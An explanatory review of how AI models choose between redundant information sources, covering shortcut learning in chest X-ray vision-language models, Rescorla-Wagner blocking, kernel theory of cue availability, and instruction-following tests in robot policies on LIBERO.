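# Which source an AI model relies on when two carry the same information

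## Why redundant sources make a model's reliance hard to see

AI models often receive the same information from more than one source. A photograph may come with a caption, a document may carry its publisher's name, and the answer to an exam question may already be in the model's training data. As long as the sources agree, the model gives the same answer whichever one it used, so nobody can tell from the answer which it relied on. The difference becomes visible when one source is missing or wrong. Machine-learning researchers have mostly studied this problem as "shortcut learning". Psychologists were studying it decades earlier, in experiments with rats and then with people.

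For example, a medical model may receive a chest X-ray together with a clinical note, and either one could reveal the diagnosis. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) gave 1,000 such pairs to eight vision-language models, which take in images and text together. Half the X-rays were normal, and the other half each showed one of five conditions, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. The models only had to answer whether each X-ray was abnormal, and OpenAI's GPT-5 got 83% of the cases right.

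A model could score 83% by checking the X-ray against the text, or without using the X-ray. GPT-5 still scored 83% when the researchers withheld the image.

### Terms

A channel is a route by which information reaches a model, such as the X-ray, the note, a metadata field, or the model's own memory. A cue is a feature within a channel that helps predict the right answer, like a white patch at the base of a lung or the words "known heart failure" in the note. Cues are redundant when each is enough, or nearly enough, to give the answer by itself.

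Two properties of a cue bear on whether a model will use it. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate them as predictivity and availability. Predictivity is how reliably the cue indicates the right answer in the training data. For a yes-or-no task it is a plain probability,

$$\rho = \Pr(\text{the answer the cue points to} = \text{the right answer}),$$

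so a cue that matches the label on 95 training items out of 100 has a predictivity of 0.95. Availability is how easily a model can extract and use the cue, apart from how predictive it is. In one of their image experiments Hermann and colleagues raised a cue's availability simply by drawing the object that carried it larger, and the network leaned towards the larger object even where it was the less predictive of the two. For a model built around a language model, a diagnosis spelled out in words is probably more available than the same diagnosis in grey pixels.

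Reliance is how much a model's output changes when one cue changes and everything else stays fixed. "Trust", said of a model, means reliance and nothing more; it implies no belief about the source. Measuring reliance takes some care, because some models change their answers under almost any disturbance. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) deals with this by subtraction. Its measure for chest X-rays is

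$$P(\text{flip} \mid \text{swap}) - P(\text{flip} \mid \text{augment}),$$

where "swap" puts in the X-ray of a patient with the opposite diagnosis and "augment" alters the original image slightly without changing what it shows. A model that depends on the diagnostic content should flip after the swap and hold steady after the alteration.

A model takes a shortcut when it uses a source that gives the answer with less work than the source its designers intended. *Prospective Clinical Indication, Post-Hoc Report Leakage, and Fusion Design* (Shahid and Iqbal, 2026) shows how easy such a shortcut can be. Shahid and Iqbal trained classifiers on 15,000 chest examinations to predict five findings, and scored them by the chance that a classifier ranks a random case with the finding above a random case without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Classifiers given two X-rays scored 0.694. Those given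 only the "indication", a short text that records why a doctor ordered the examination, scored 0.749. Those given the radiologist's finished report scored 0.979, unsurprisingly, since software had extracted the correct labels from that same report. Deleting the names of the five findings and their synonyms from the report still left the score above 0.973.

The comparison between indication and images somewhat favors the text, because the image network had trained on everyday photographs and the text network on clinical writing. Still, the indication is written before anyone reads the X-ray, and a radiologist would use it too, whereas the report is written only after someone has read the X-ray. Restrepo and colleagues call their text "clinical history" in some places and "report" in others, so some of GPT-5's 83% from text alone may come from findings already stated in the text.

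### A thousand items

Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no items, and the answer to half of them is yes. The intended cue gives the correct answer on every item. The shortcut cue agrees with it on 950 items and contradicts it on the other 50. Three models could then score as follows.

| What the model does | All 1,000 items | The 50 items where the cues disagree | All 1,000 items, cheap cue deleted |
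|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the intended cue | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Uses only the cheap cue | 95% | 0% | about 50%, by guessing |
| Follows the cheap cue if there is one, otherwise the intended cue | 95% | 0% | 100% |

The model that uses only the easier cue scores 95% on the ordinary test but fails all 50 items where the cues disagree. The score looks good, and most people would attribute the missing five points to hard items or bad labels.

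The ordinary test score depends only weakly on which cue a model follows. Let $r$ be the share of disagreements on which the model follows the simple cue. The 50 disagreements make up 5% of the test, so the model's ordinary score is $1 - 0.05r$, while its score on the disagreements alone is $1 - r$. As $r$ rises from 0 to 1, the ordinary score falls from 100% to 95%, and the score on the disagreements falls from 100% to 0%. More generally, if the simple cue has predictivity $p$, the ordinary score is $1 - (1-p)r$, which depends less on $r$ as $p$ increases. At $p = 1$ it does not depend on $r$ at all, so adding more test items of the same kind does not help.

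Ordinary good practice can make a model's reliance even harder to see. If a test builder throws out the 50 items where the sources disagree as probable labelling errors, all three models will score 100%. A reviewer who reads 20 random items has more than a one-in-three chance of seeing no disagreement.

### Can read, does use, would follow

People who ask whether a model "looks at" the X-ray may be asking whether it can extract the information from the X-ray when given nothing else, whether it uses the X-ray when other sources are present as usual, or whether it would follow the X-ray when another source contradicts it. The answers can differ for the same model, as they do in Restrepo and colleagues' results.

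| Model | Matching text and X-ray | Text only | X-ray only | Opposite text: answers that fit the X-ray | Opposite X-ray: answers that fit the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 83% | 67% | 18% | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 83% | 68% | 17% | 82% |
| Qwen2-VL | 81% | 80% | 50% | 20% | 80% |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 78% | 78% | 50% | 20% | 78% |

GPT-5 can read the X-ray to some extent, since 67% is well above chance, but it hardly uses the X-ray when the text is present. Consider a model that ignores X-rays completely and reads the text with 83% accuracy. Given the text of a patient with the opposite diagnosis, it would match the X-ray 17% of the time. Given the opposite X-ray, it would match the text 83% of the time. GPT-5 is within one percentage point of both figures, although these are totals, and individual answers that flipped in opposite directions could cancel out. Prompting the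 models to put the image first made no meaningful difference.

Qwen2-VL behaved almost identically to the other model when text and X-ray conflicted, but it did no better than chance when given only the X-ray. An overseer who ran only the conflict test would put the two models in the same class, even though Qwen2-VL needs to learn to read X-rays, while the other model can already read them and needs to use that ability.

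The same gap between reading information and using it also appears inside models. Researchers often look for information with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read it from a model's internal activations. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not whether the model's later computations use it, as Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions in vision models that count objects. In the final layer, probes recovered the count accurately from the activations at the objects' positions, but overwriting those activations did not change the answer. In the middle layers, overwriting the activations at those positions changed the answer, even though probes could recover little about the count from them.

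Whether a model would follow a cue also depends on the cue's quality. In *Beyond Modality Preference* (2026), researchers gradually degraded the images given to the model Qwen3. Its accuracy declined gradually when it had only the images, but when a text contradicted them, it switched sharply from the image's answer to the text's.

### Rats, ridges and robots

The study of competing cues began with animal learning. Kamin (1967), in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, trained rats to press a bar for food and then taught them that a noise came before a shock, so that they stopped pressing when they heard it. After 16 such trials, he added a light to the noise for eight more, then tested the light alone. He divided the number of presses during the signal by that number plus the presses in an equal period just before it, so 0.50 means the signal has no effect and values near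 zero mean the rat has almost stopped pressing. Rats trained on the noise and light together from the start scored 0.05 for the light. Rats already trained on the noise showed what psychologists call blocking: they scored 0.45, practically the same as rats that had never had the light paired with a shock (0.44).

The trained rats noticed the light, though Kamin first supposed they did not. Across 153 animals, the median ratio rose from 0.02 to 0.15 on the first trial with the light added, before they could have learned from its consequences. When the light meant that no shock would follow, rats began to distinguish the noise alone from the noise with the light after a single trial. So the rats could perceive the light and learn from it, but they learned nothing about it while it was, in Kamin's word, "redundant". The Rescorla-Wagner model, which *PALMS* (Fixman, Abati and colleagues, 2026)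 describes as a landmark of learning theory, accounts for blocking by tying learning to the error in the combined prediction from all the cues present.

Researchers who study human perception have paid more attention to the benefits of redundancy. According to Ernst (2006), one estimate can replace another that is missing or degraded, and combining two estimates can give a more reliable one than either alone. To find out how people weigh their senses, experimenters make the senses disagree slightly. In one experiment, people looked at a ridge while a device under their fingers made it feel a little taller than it looked, and the height they reported showed how much weight they gave each sense. They gave more weight to whichever sense was more reliable at the moment, close to the statistical ideal.

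Later results are mixed. *Humans optimally integrate cutaneous and proprioceptive cues in haptic size perception* (Allen and Goldreich, 2026) found near-ideal weighting between two cues within the sense of touch. In *Cue combination and individual differences during weight judgements*, 24 of 30 people judged more precisely with sight and touch together than with their better single sense, but the group fell short of the ideal. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) has since applied the method to vision-language models and to robot policies, which are networks that choose a robot's movements.

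### Contradicting a cue and taking it away

The ridge experiment is a conflict experiment, in which two cues point to different answers and the experimenter sees which cue determines the answer. In a removal experiment, the experimenter deletes or degrades one cue and measures how much performance drops.

Removal and conflict tests can give very different results for the same model. GPT-5's accuracy fell 16 points when the text was removed and 65 points when it was replaced with an opposite text. The model can fall back on the X-ray when the text is missing, but a wrong text is still there for it to follow. The third model in the thousand-item example shows the largest possible gap, with a perfect score after removal and zero under conflict. Roughly, removal measures how well a model can replace a cue, and conflict measures which cue prevails.

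Removing a cue is also hard to interpret because the model still has to answer without it. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked models whether an X-ray showed a named finding. With no image, Qwen3-VL-32B kept 64% of its correct answers. With random noise or a photograph of a cat in place of the X-ray, it answered no every time and kept at most 41%. Both numbers partly reflect the model's default answer. When the researchers swapped in a real X-ray from a patient with the opposite label, the model changed 48% of its correct answers. It also changed 26% when the new patient had the same label, so only the difference, about 23 points, reflects the finding itself.

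Disabling components inside a network can also understate how much the model relies on them. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which later components partly compensated for the disabled ones.

Conflict experiments also have weaknesses. A healthy patient's note paired with a diseased patient's X-ray is an odd input, perhaps unlike anything in training, and a model's response to the contradiction may not match the weight it gives each source when the two agree. The experimenters also have to decide which source counts as right. Restrepo and colleagues chose the X-ray because they considered it the primary evidence and the text a later interpretation of it.

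### What a passed test leaves open

If a model passes a test by using the easier source, the result gives an overseer, meaning anyone responsible for checking a model before or during its use, no information about cases where that source is missing or wrong. Lotfinia and colleagues tested a language model that received only the question and never an X-ray. On a set of 452 questions it scored 91.8%, ahead of Gemma-4-26B, which does use the image. The finding asked about was present in all 452 cases, and the language model tended to answer yes. On another 1,400 questions, where yes was correct slightly less than half the time, it scored 46.4%.

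The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) includes a case that shows how this might happen in a clinic. Three general-purpose models were given a film showing cancer that had spread throughout both lungs, and from the image alone they read it as pneumonia or COVID-19. When they also had the patient's history, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 identified the cancer, while GPT-5.4 still answered pneumonia. This is a single case chosen by the developer of a competing product, and using the history is proper practice when drafting a report. But a hospital that had tested Gemini or Claude only with full histories would have seen a correct diagnosis and could easily have credited it to the film, even though a patient with the same film and no history on record would be misdiagnosed with pneumonia or COVID-19.

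## Theory and small networks: why learning favours one of two sufficient cues

Each training step adjusts a neural network according to the gap between its answer and the right one. Once one cue produces the right answer, little error remains, so the network learns little about a second cue that gives the same answer. The Rescorla-Wagner model of 1972, which accounts for the blocking in Kamin's rats, expresses this idea in one equation.

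### Error-driven learning

In the model every cue has an associative strength $V$, which is how strongly the cue by itself predicts the outcome. After each trial, the strength of every cue that was present changes by

$$\Delta V_x = \alpha_x \,\beta\,\Big(\lambda - \sum_i V_i\Big).$$

Here $\alpha_x$ is the salience of cue $x$ (a loud tone has more than a faint one), $\beta$ is a learning rate that depends on the outcome, and $\lambda$ is the outcome, for example 1 when the shock comes and 0 when it does not. The sum runs over all the cues present. The term in brackets is the prediction error. Because all the cues share it, what an animal learns about one cue depends on what the others already predict.

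Suppose cue A has a salience of 0.3 and cue B a salience of 0.1, both come before the outcome on every trial, and $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are 1. On the first trial the error is 1, so A gains 0.3 and B gains 0.1. On the second the error is 0.6, so A gains 0.18 and B gains 0.06. They keep gaining at this ratio until their strengths add up to 1, which leaves A with 0.75 and B with 0.25. B would have reached 1 if trained alone, and psychologists call this shortfall overshadowing.

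Now suppose the experimenter trains A alone until its strength is 1, and only then adds B. The error is already zero, so B gains no strength however long training continues, an effect called blocking. If A had only reached 0.95, the two cues would divide the remaining 0.05 three to one in A's favour, and B would end at about 0.01.

Making the late cue more salient strengthens it, but it remains much weaker than an unblocked cue. Fixman and colleagues simulated an experiment in which rats had 12 trials with A, then four with A and B together and four with two new cues, C and D. With their settings, the equation gives B a final strength of 0.08 and D, the unblocked control, 0.19. Doubling the salience of both raises these to 0.13 and 0.34. B still has only 39% of D's strength, because training on A had left 39% of the error to learn from.

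Mackintosh's rival theory is that blocking occurs because animals attend less to cues that turn out to be redundant. When Fixman and colleagues simulated an extended version of that theory, extra salience barely strengthened the blocked cue. The error account has the more direct counterpart in neural networks. Sutton and Barto noted in 1981 that the Rescorla-Wagner equation is the same as the delta rule, an early method for training one-layer networks (Qiao, 2025, *Attention as Conditioning*).

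In this simple kind of learner, overshadowing and blocking are permanent only if the cues never disagree. Take the thousand-item test again, where one cue is always right and the other matches it 95% of the time. Give the perfect cue a salience of 0.1 and the imperfect one 0.3, and code cues and outcome as +1 or −1. Averaged over trials, the equation then gives these strengths:

| Training steps | Perfect cue, low salience | 95% cue, high salience |
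|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.83 | 0.16 |
| In the long run | 1 | 0 |

At step 10 the learner follows the imperfect cue whenever the two disagree. Those disagreements keep producing errors that only the perfect cue can remove, so the learner eventually stops relying on the imperfect one. If the cues had never disagreed in the training data, the 3-to-1 split would have stayed.

### Blocking inside attention layers

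Language models also use a component called attention to form associations while they read a prompt, without changing their weights. In linear attention, a family of variants that need less computation, the model keeps a memory of fixed size and writes each new association into it as a "key", which corresponds to the cue, and a "value", which corresponds to the outcome. Qiao matched the rules that several variants use to write to this memory with theories of conditioning, and worked out which rules produce blocking. The measure of blocking is 1 minus the ratio of the response to the blocked cue to the response to a control cue, so 0 means no blocking and 1 means complete blocking.

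| Variant | What a new pairing does to the memory | Blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Plain linear attention | Adds the whole association | 0 |
| Decay rule (as in RetNet) | Adds the whole association, while older ones fade | 0 |
| DeltaNet | Adds only what the memory failed to predict | 0.94 |
| Gated DeltaNet | As DeltaNet, while older associations fade | Positive, but shrinks as joint trials continue |
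| Softmax attention | Keeps every past item and retrieves by similarity | Practically none, in trained models |

DeltaNet's rule is the Rescorla-Wagner equation term for term. The 0.94 comes from eight trials with the first cue at a learning rate of 0.3. Each trial removes 30% of the remaining error, so $0.7^8$, or about 6%, is left when the second cue arrives, and the second cue gains only about 6% of the weight it would otherwise have gained. Plain linear attention has no error term, so it writes the second cue at full strength whether or not the memory already predicts the outcome.

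These properties follow from the equations, but training could in principle have removed them. Qiao therefore trained small models of one or two layers on general association tasks, then gave them a blocking experiment that was not in their training. Qiao tested the added cue by pairing it with another cue that predicted a different outcome. If the added cue was blocked, the other cue should determine the answer. Among the one-layer models, the blocking score was 0.26 for DeltaNet, 0.02 for plain linear attention and 0.01 for softmax attention, the standard kind in large language models.

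So two cues in a prompt do not necessarily compete the way two cues in training do. Gradient descent, which is error-driven, sets the weights of all these models, but Qiao's comparison covers only the associations a model forms while processing a prompt.

DeltaNet's error-correcting memory also updates only the cues that are present, so adding examples of one cue alone may not reduce a model's reliance on the other. Suppose A and B appear together with an outcome, and later A appears alone with the same outcome. A person might conclude that B was probably irrelevant, but DeltaNet's rule leaves B's strength at 0.5. MesaNet, a variant that recomputes the best fit to everything in the prompt, reduces it to zero.

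### Separating predictivity from availability

Salience in the Rescorla-Wagner model is a number the modeler chooses. To find out what makes one cue easier for a network to use, Hermann and colleagues built artificial data in which they could set predictivity and availability separately.

Their generator first picks a label $y$, either +1 or −1. It then draws two numbers, a "core" cue $z_c$ and a "shortcut" cue $z_s$, from bell curves centered on $y\mu_c$ and $y\mu_s$ with a standard deviation of 1. The sign of each number is a guess at the label, and a larger $\mu$ makes the guess more reliable:

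$$\rho = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\tfrac{\mu}{\sqrt{2}}\right)\right).$$

A $\mu$ of 1.28 gives a predictivity of 0.9, for example. Finally the generator hides both cues in a list of 100 numbers,

$$x = a_s z_s w_s + a_c z_c w_c,$$

where $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions and $a_s$ and $a_c$ are amplifications. The network receives only $x$. Raising $a_s$ makes the shortcut cue louder without making it any more reliable. The researchers could also make a cue harder to extract by passing it through layers of random nonlinear functions, which they call nesting.

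A network that uses the shortcut cue somewhat is not necessarily making a mistake, since the cue does carry information. With predictivities of 0.9 and 0.85 and the correlation of 0.6 that Hermann and colleagues used, the statistically best classifier gives the core cue about two and a half times the weight of the shortcut. They therefore define

$$\text{shortcut bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{model}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}.$$

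Reliance is measured on 900 test points that cover all combinations of the two cues evenly, including many where the cues disagree. The score compares how closely the network's answers follow the sign of the shortcut cue with how closely they follow the sign of the core cue. It ranges from 1, when only the shortcut cue matters, to −1, when only the core cue does.

When both cues had a predictivity of 0.9, the networks relied more on the one that was amplified more. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive, and in one such case the bias towards it reached 0.53. The bias also rose with the number of layers when the shortcut was amplified 64 times as much as the other cue and had a predictivity of 0.85, against 0.9 for the other cue.

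Linear networks had little bias, but adding a single hidden layer of nonlinear units produced one, whether the units were ReLU (which pass positive inputs on and turn negative ones into zero) or tanh. In overshadowing, by contrast, salience decided the outcome even in a learner that only adds up its cues. The difference probably lies in the data. Overshadowing needs cues that always occur together, whereas Hermann and colleagues' cues are each wrong at least 10% of the time, often on different items. A linear network therefore has one best way to weight them, and salience affects only how soon training reaches it. The nonlinear networks kept a bias even though the cues disagreed on many items.

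Hermann and colleagues found the same pattern with photographs when they trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, to tell water birds from land birds. They kept the bird's predictivity at 0.99 and varied how often a water bird had water behind it. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on photographs with mismatched backgrounds fell much further than it would for an optimal classifier. Shrinking the background or removing its color raised accuracy again. Backgrounds are amplified because they fill many pixels, and Hermann and colleagues suggest the same is true of texture, which image classifiers tend to follow over shape.

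### The kernel argument and cue frequency

To explain why loudness matters in a nonlinear network but not in a linear one, Hermann and colleagues use the fact that training a very wide network is approximately the same as kernel regression, a simpler procedure. A kernel measures how similar two inputs are. Under the kernel used here, the "neural tangent kernel", two inputs are similar if a training step on one also changes the network's answer to the other. The network's answer to a new input is then a combination of the training labels, weighted according to these similarities. A kernel can be split into eigenfunctions, which are patterns across the inputs. Each has an eigenvalue, and the network learns patterns with larger eigenvalues faster.

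Hermann and colleagues analysed how much the network's predictions change when one cue is amplified slightly more. In a linear network, the predictions are equally sensitive to both cues, whatever their amplifications. A ReLU network is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product $a\mu$, where $a$ is the cue's amplification and $\mu$ sets its predictivity. So if two cues are equally predictive, the more amplified one has more influence. Predictivities of 0.85 and 0.9 correspond to $\mu$ values of 1.04 and 1.28, so in theory the less predictive cue has more influence once its amplification exceeds 1.24 times the other's.

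The proof covers two-layer networks, assumes the cues have very little noise, and replaces the true ReLU kernel with a polynomial approximation, so that figure is not a threshold to expect in practice. The proof also establishes the direction of the bias better than its size. The two sensitivities are identical up to the eighth derivative and differ only in the ninth, so a small change in loudness has a tiny effect.

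Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, applied the same tools to another source of availability, namely how many training examples contain the cue. In many datasets, most examples share a convenient but unreliable attribute (most water birds are photographed over water), and a small group lacks it. Lim and colleagues modeled such data as clusters of different sizes and analyzed a linear network. Large clusters correspond to large eigenvalues, and the error on the pattern with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ shrinks over training time $t$ as

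$$e^{-\eta \lambda_i t},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If one eigenvalue is ten times another, then at the moment when 1% of the error on the larger pattern is left, 63% of the error on the smaller one remains.

They also found that the larger cluster keeps its advantage after training has finished. For clusters whose centers lie in unrelated directions, at distance $m$ from the origin, the final weight on the direction of cluster $k$ is

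$$w_k = \frac{\pi_k m}{S + \pi_k m^2},$$

where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data and $S$ is the average spread within clusters. Take two clusters with 90% and 10% of the data and set $m$ to 1. If the spread is 0.5, the weights are 0.64 and 0.17. If the spread is only 0.01, they are 0.99 and 0.91, and the imbalance in the data hardly matters. So a rare group loses influence mainly when the data as a whole vary a lot within clusters. Because $S$ weights each cluster by its size, the spread of the large cluster counts most: with a spread of 0.5 there and none in the small cluster, the weights are still 0.67 and 0.18.

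Hermann and colleagues found linear networks nearly unbiased, and the apparent disagreement with this result may come at least partly from what each paper measures. The weights in Lim and colleagues' formula are those of the best linear fit to the data. Hermann and colleagues subtract the optimal reliance from the model's reliance, so their measure would leave out at least part of what Lim and colleagues describe. A model can follow the majority's cue because that is the best available summary of lopsided data, or it can follow a cue more than the data justify. An overseer would dislike either, but better data would be the natural remedy for the first problem.

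Earlier work attributed shortcuts to the tendency of common training methods to push a network's answers as far from the decision boundary as possible. Lim and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty on large outputs. As the penalty grows, the solution approaches the squared-error solution, which still depends on cluster size, so the push for large margins is not the only cause of shortcuts.

They then measured availability in a pretrained ResNet-18 by how closely a set of labels matched the kernel's leading eigenfunctions. On photographs of birds and of faces, the shortcut labels had higher availability than the true labels. This fits the theory, but the researchers had chosen the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's test predictions, so a match between those labels and the network's answers was expected. They acknowledge other limits. The theory describes linear networks, and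 its result on learning speed assumes infinite width. A cluster farther from the origin is learned faster but can receive a smaller final weight, so eigenvalues may poorly predict what the network relies on after training. Their measure can also miss a shortcut if a stronger one is present.

Kernel theories treat the kernel as fixed, but real networks change which features they extract as they train. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) try to model this change. They treat each training example as a player in a game that can push the network to improve either its shortcut circuitry or its core circuitry. Pushes that agree with the batch average reduce the loss more, so they become more common. In their analysis, a network trained on all the data at once settles on the shortcut. Training on small random batches leads it to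 the core cue instead, because the randomness moves the network away from the shortcut.

The experiments used handwritten digits whose color was a clue to the label. The network learned the color first and came to rely mainly on the digit's shape only later. Adding random noise to the images strengthened the bias toward color, and using smaller batches weakened it. These results count against the idea that a network keeps relying on whatever it learns first. The proof is less persuasive because it assumes that separate circuits for the two cues already exist early in training and do not affect each other.

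### When one source adds almost no information

The theories so far are about how a network learns, but another argument needs only the statistics of the data. Roboticists developed it for robot policies that receive a camera image and a written instruction. People usually collect the training data by repeating one task in one setting, so a scene with a closed cabinet nearly always comes with the instruction "open the cabinet". Each demonstration also contains many images but only one instruction.

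Let $v$ be the scene, $\ell$ the instruction and $a$ the action. $H(\ell \mid v)$ is the conditional entropy of the instruction, the uncertainty about it that remains for someone who can see the scene. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, start from the assumption that this is at most a small number $\varepsilon$. An instruction cannot tell the robot more about the action than there was left to learn about the instruction, so

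$$0 \le H(a \mid v) - H(a \mid v, \ell) \le H(\ell \mid v) \le \varepsilon.$$

The difference in the middle is also the gap between the lowest loss a policy can reach without the instruction and the lowest it can reach with it. Ignoring the instruction therefore raises the lowest achievable loss by at most $\varepsilon$.

Suppose there are ten tasks, the scene points to the right one 99% of the time, and the other 1% is spread evenly over the remaining nine. Then

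$$H(\ell \mid v) = -0.99\log_2 0.99 - 0.01\log_2\frac{0.01}{9} \approx 0.11 \text{ bits}.$$

Without a scene, and with all ten tasks equally likely, the uncertainty would be $\log_2 10$, or 3.32 bits. The maximum penalty changes with the scene's reliability as follows.

| How often the scene gives the right task | Most that ignoring the instruction can cost |
|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 3.32 bits |
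| 50% | 2.58 bits |
| 90% | 0.79 bits |
| 99% | 0.11 bits |
| 100% | 0 bits |

This is the average loss per decision on data like the training set. A robot that ignores instructions would attempt the wrong task in only one of a hundred episodes like those in training. If its owner started asking for unusual tasks in familiar scenes, it could fail every time.

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, derive the same bound and call the result "information collapse". Both groups draw a stronger conclusion than the bound supports. Xu and colleagues argue that the shortcut makes the trained policy use only vision. Lian and colleagues argue that a deterministic link between scene and instruction in theory prevents the policy from learning any further dependence on the instruction. But the bound shows only that ignoring the instruction raises the loss very little. As long as $\varepsilon$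 is above zero, the policy with the lowest loss still uses the instruction. When $\varepsilon$ is zero, a policy that ignores the instruction can reach the same loss as one that uses it.

Something else must determine which cue the network uses, and error-driven learning is a good candidate. If the network learns to act from the scene first, the instruction can add at most $\varepsilon$ of improvement, which is close to blocking. If the network can already follow instructions, a new visual cue may add nothing. Xie and Alanwar found this in a robot policy that failed to learn a colored tag, even though the tag identified the task in every training image. Under the bound, the policy could have dropped either the tag or the instruction.

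The argument also applies to other pairs of sources, such as an image and its caption. The image can remove at most the uncertainty about the answer that the caption leaves. If captions in the training data usually determine the answer, a model loses little by not using the image.

### Early, loud or simple

All these accounts predict that a network can learn to rely heavily on one of two sufficient cues, and that the pressure to change this comes from examples where the cues disagree. They differ on which cue the network favours. In blocking, it is the cue learned first. In Hermann and colleagues' theory, it is the cue with the greater amplitude, adjusted for predictivity, and in Lim and colleagues' account, it is the cue shared by more examples. Other accounts hold that being simpler, in the sense of taking fewer steps to compute, is an advantage in itself.

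In ordinary training, the effects of simplicity and learning order are hard to tell apart, because simple cues are usually also learned first. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) separates them by training a network on the hard feature until the network has mastered it, and only then on the easy one. This narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still took up more of the network's internal activity. Order therefore explains part of the effect, and complexity seems to explain some of the rest. The easy feature also had an advantage before training began, since a simple readout could recover it from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. These are all measurements of internal activity, and the feature that dominates there may not be the one that most influences the network's answers.

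When the cues arrive through separate channels, the order of learning may matter more. *Modality Competition* (2022) analyzes networks that process each channel separately and combine the results only at the end. It proves that such a network, trained on all channels together, can do worse than the best network trained on a single channel. A network with one channel has no competing signal and learns that channel's pattern early on. According to Xie and Alanwar's summary of the result, a jointly trained network learns the channel that reduces the loss first and fails to learn the other. The Rescorla-Wagner equation does not predict that adding a source of information can make a model worse.

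Most of this theory describes small networks that start from random weights and learn one task with two cues. A large pretrained model has already learned to use some cues easily, which could reverse the predictions. For example, if fine-tuning data contain a large, bright visual cue and a short sentence, the amplitude account predicts that the model will rely on the visual cue. But a model trained on trillions of words may extract the sentence far more easily. That result would fit the theories if the sentence counts as more available, but predicting it requires first measuring availability in the pretrained model, as Lim and colleagues did for one image classifier.

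Kernel theory best describes wide, shallow networks, but *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) warns that conclusions from such networks do not transfer to the deep networks used in practice. It studied pairs of equally informative sources, such as the two images from a stereo camera, and found that the early phase of training still affected how well the networks combined them. It also suggests that pretraining on one channel, such as text, and attaching others afterwards produces a model that misses information available only by combining the channels.

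Large models also choose between sources while reading a prompt, when they are not being trained. Of the results here, only Qiao's cover this case, and the models trained in that work had one or two layers. Unlike a network trained from scratch on two numerical cues, a large language model may have learned from its training data that captions usually match their pictures or that some publishers make more mistakes than others, and a user can tell it which source to follow.

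## Training experiments with robot policies and language models

Researchers can use robot policies to test these theories on large pretrained models, because they can choose what each cue predicts in the training data. A vision-language-action policy controls a robot using camera images and a written instruction. Developers usually start with a vision-language model and add a component that generates movements. They then train the policy to reproduce the movements in demonstrations, which are recordings of the task done correctly.

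Many of the experiments use LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm handles objects. LIBERO groups its tasks into suites, which differ in how much the instruction adds to what the cameras show. In LIBERO-Goal, all ten tasks share one scene, so only the instruction identifies the task. In LIBERO-Object, each task has its own arrangement of objects, so a policy can identify the task from the scene alone. The ten tasks in LIBERO-Spatial share one goal and differ only in where the objects start. Lian and colleagues measured what the instructions contribute by training one policy with instructions and another without.

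| Suite | Success, trained with instructions | Success, trained without |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| LIBERO-Long (tasks with several steps) | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

Outside LIBERO-Goal, a policy could ignore its instructions and lose fewer than eight points, which is the situation the information bound describes. These scores do not show whether a policy trained with instructions actually ignores them.

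### Swapping the instruction

Xie and Alanwar tested this by keeping the starting scene fixed and giving the policy the instruction for a different task that was possible in that scene. They ran 21,350 episodes with OpenVLA-OFT, which has openly available weights, and 5,400 with π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence. After each movement, a program checked which task, if any, the robot had completed. They also replaced the instruction with random letters or an empty string.

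| Test | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal, swapped instruction: completes the instructed task | 97% | 97% |
| Object, swapped instruction: completes the instructed task | 0–1% | 28% |
| Object, swapped instruction: completes the scene's usual task | 97–100% | 30% |
| Object, swapped instruction: completes neither | at most 3% | 42% |
| Object, unreadable instruction: completes the scene's usual task | 97–100% | 62–72% |
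| Spatial, unreadable instruction: completes the scene's usual task | 61–64% | 76–79% |

OpenVLA-OFT followed the instruction almost perfectly when nothing else identified the task, but hardly followed it when the scene layout also identified the task. In LIBERO-Goal, its success rate fell to 74% when only the content words were left and to 67% when 30% of the words were deleted. When the instruction was unreadable, it carried out one default task, such as turning on the stove. LIBERO-Spatial could not be used to test swapped instructions because its ten tasks have the same goal.

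Most of these OpenVLA-OFT policies were trained on a single suite, so differences between networks could have caused the contrast. Xie and Alanwar therefore repeated the test with one policy trained on all four suites. It completed the swapped instruction in 98% of LIBERO-Goal episodes and 0% of LIBERO-Object episodes. A single policy can follow the instruction in one scene and ignore it in another, so an overseer who tested it only in LIBERO-Goal scenes would overestimate how well it follows instructions.

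The π0.5 policy still relied partly on the redundant instruction, but it was not dependable. On 42% of swapped episodes in LIBERO-Object, it completed neither the instructed task nor the scene's usual one. Xie and Alanwar attribute the difference between the two policies to their training recipes, but the policies also differ in design and pretraining data, so the comparison cannot isolate one cause.

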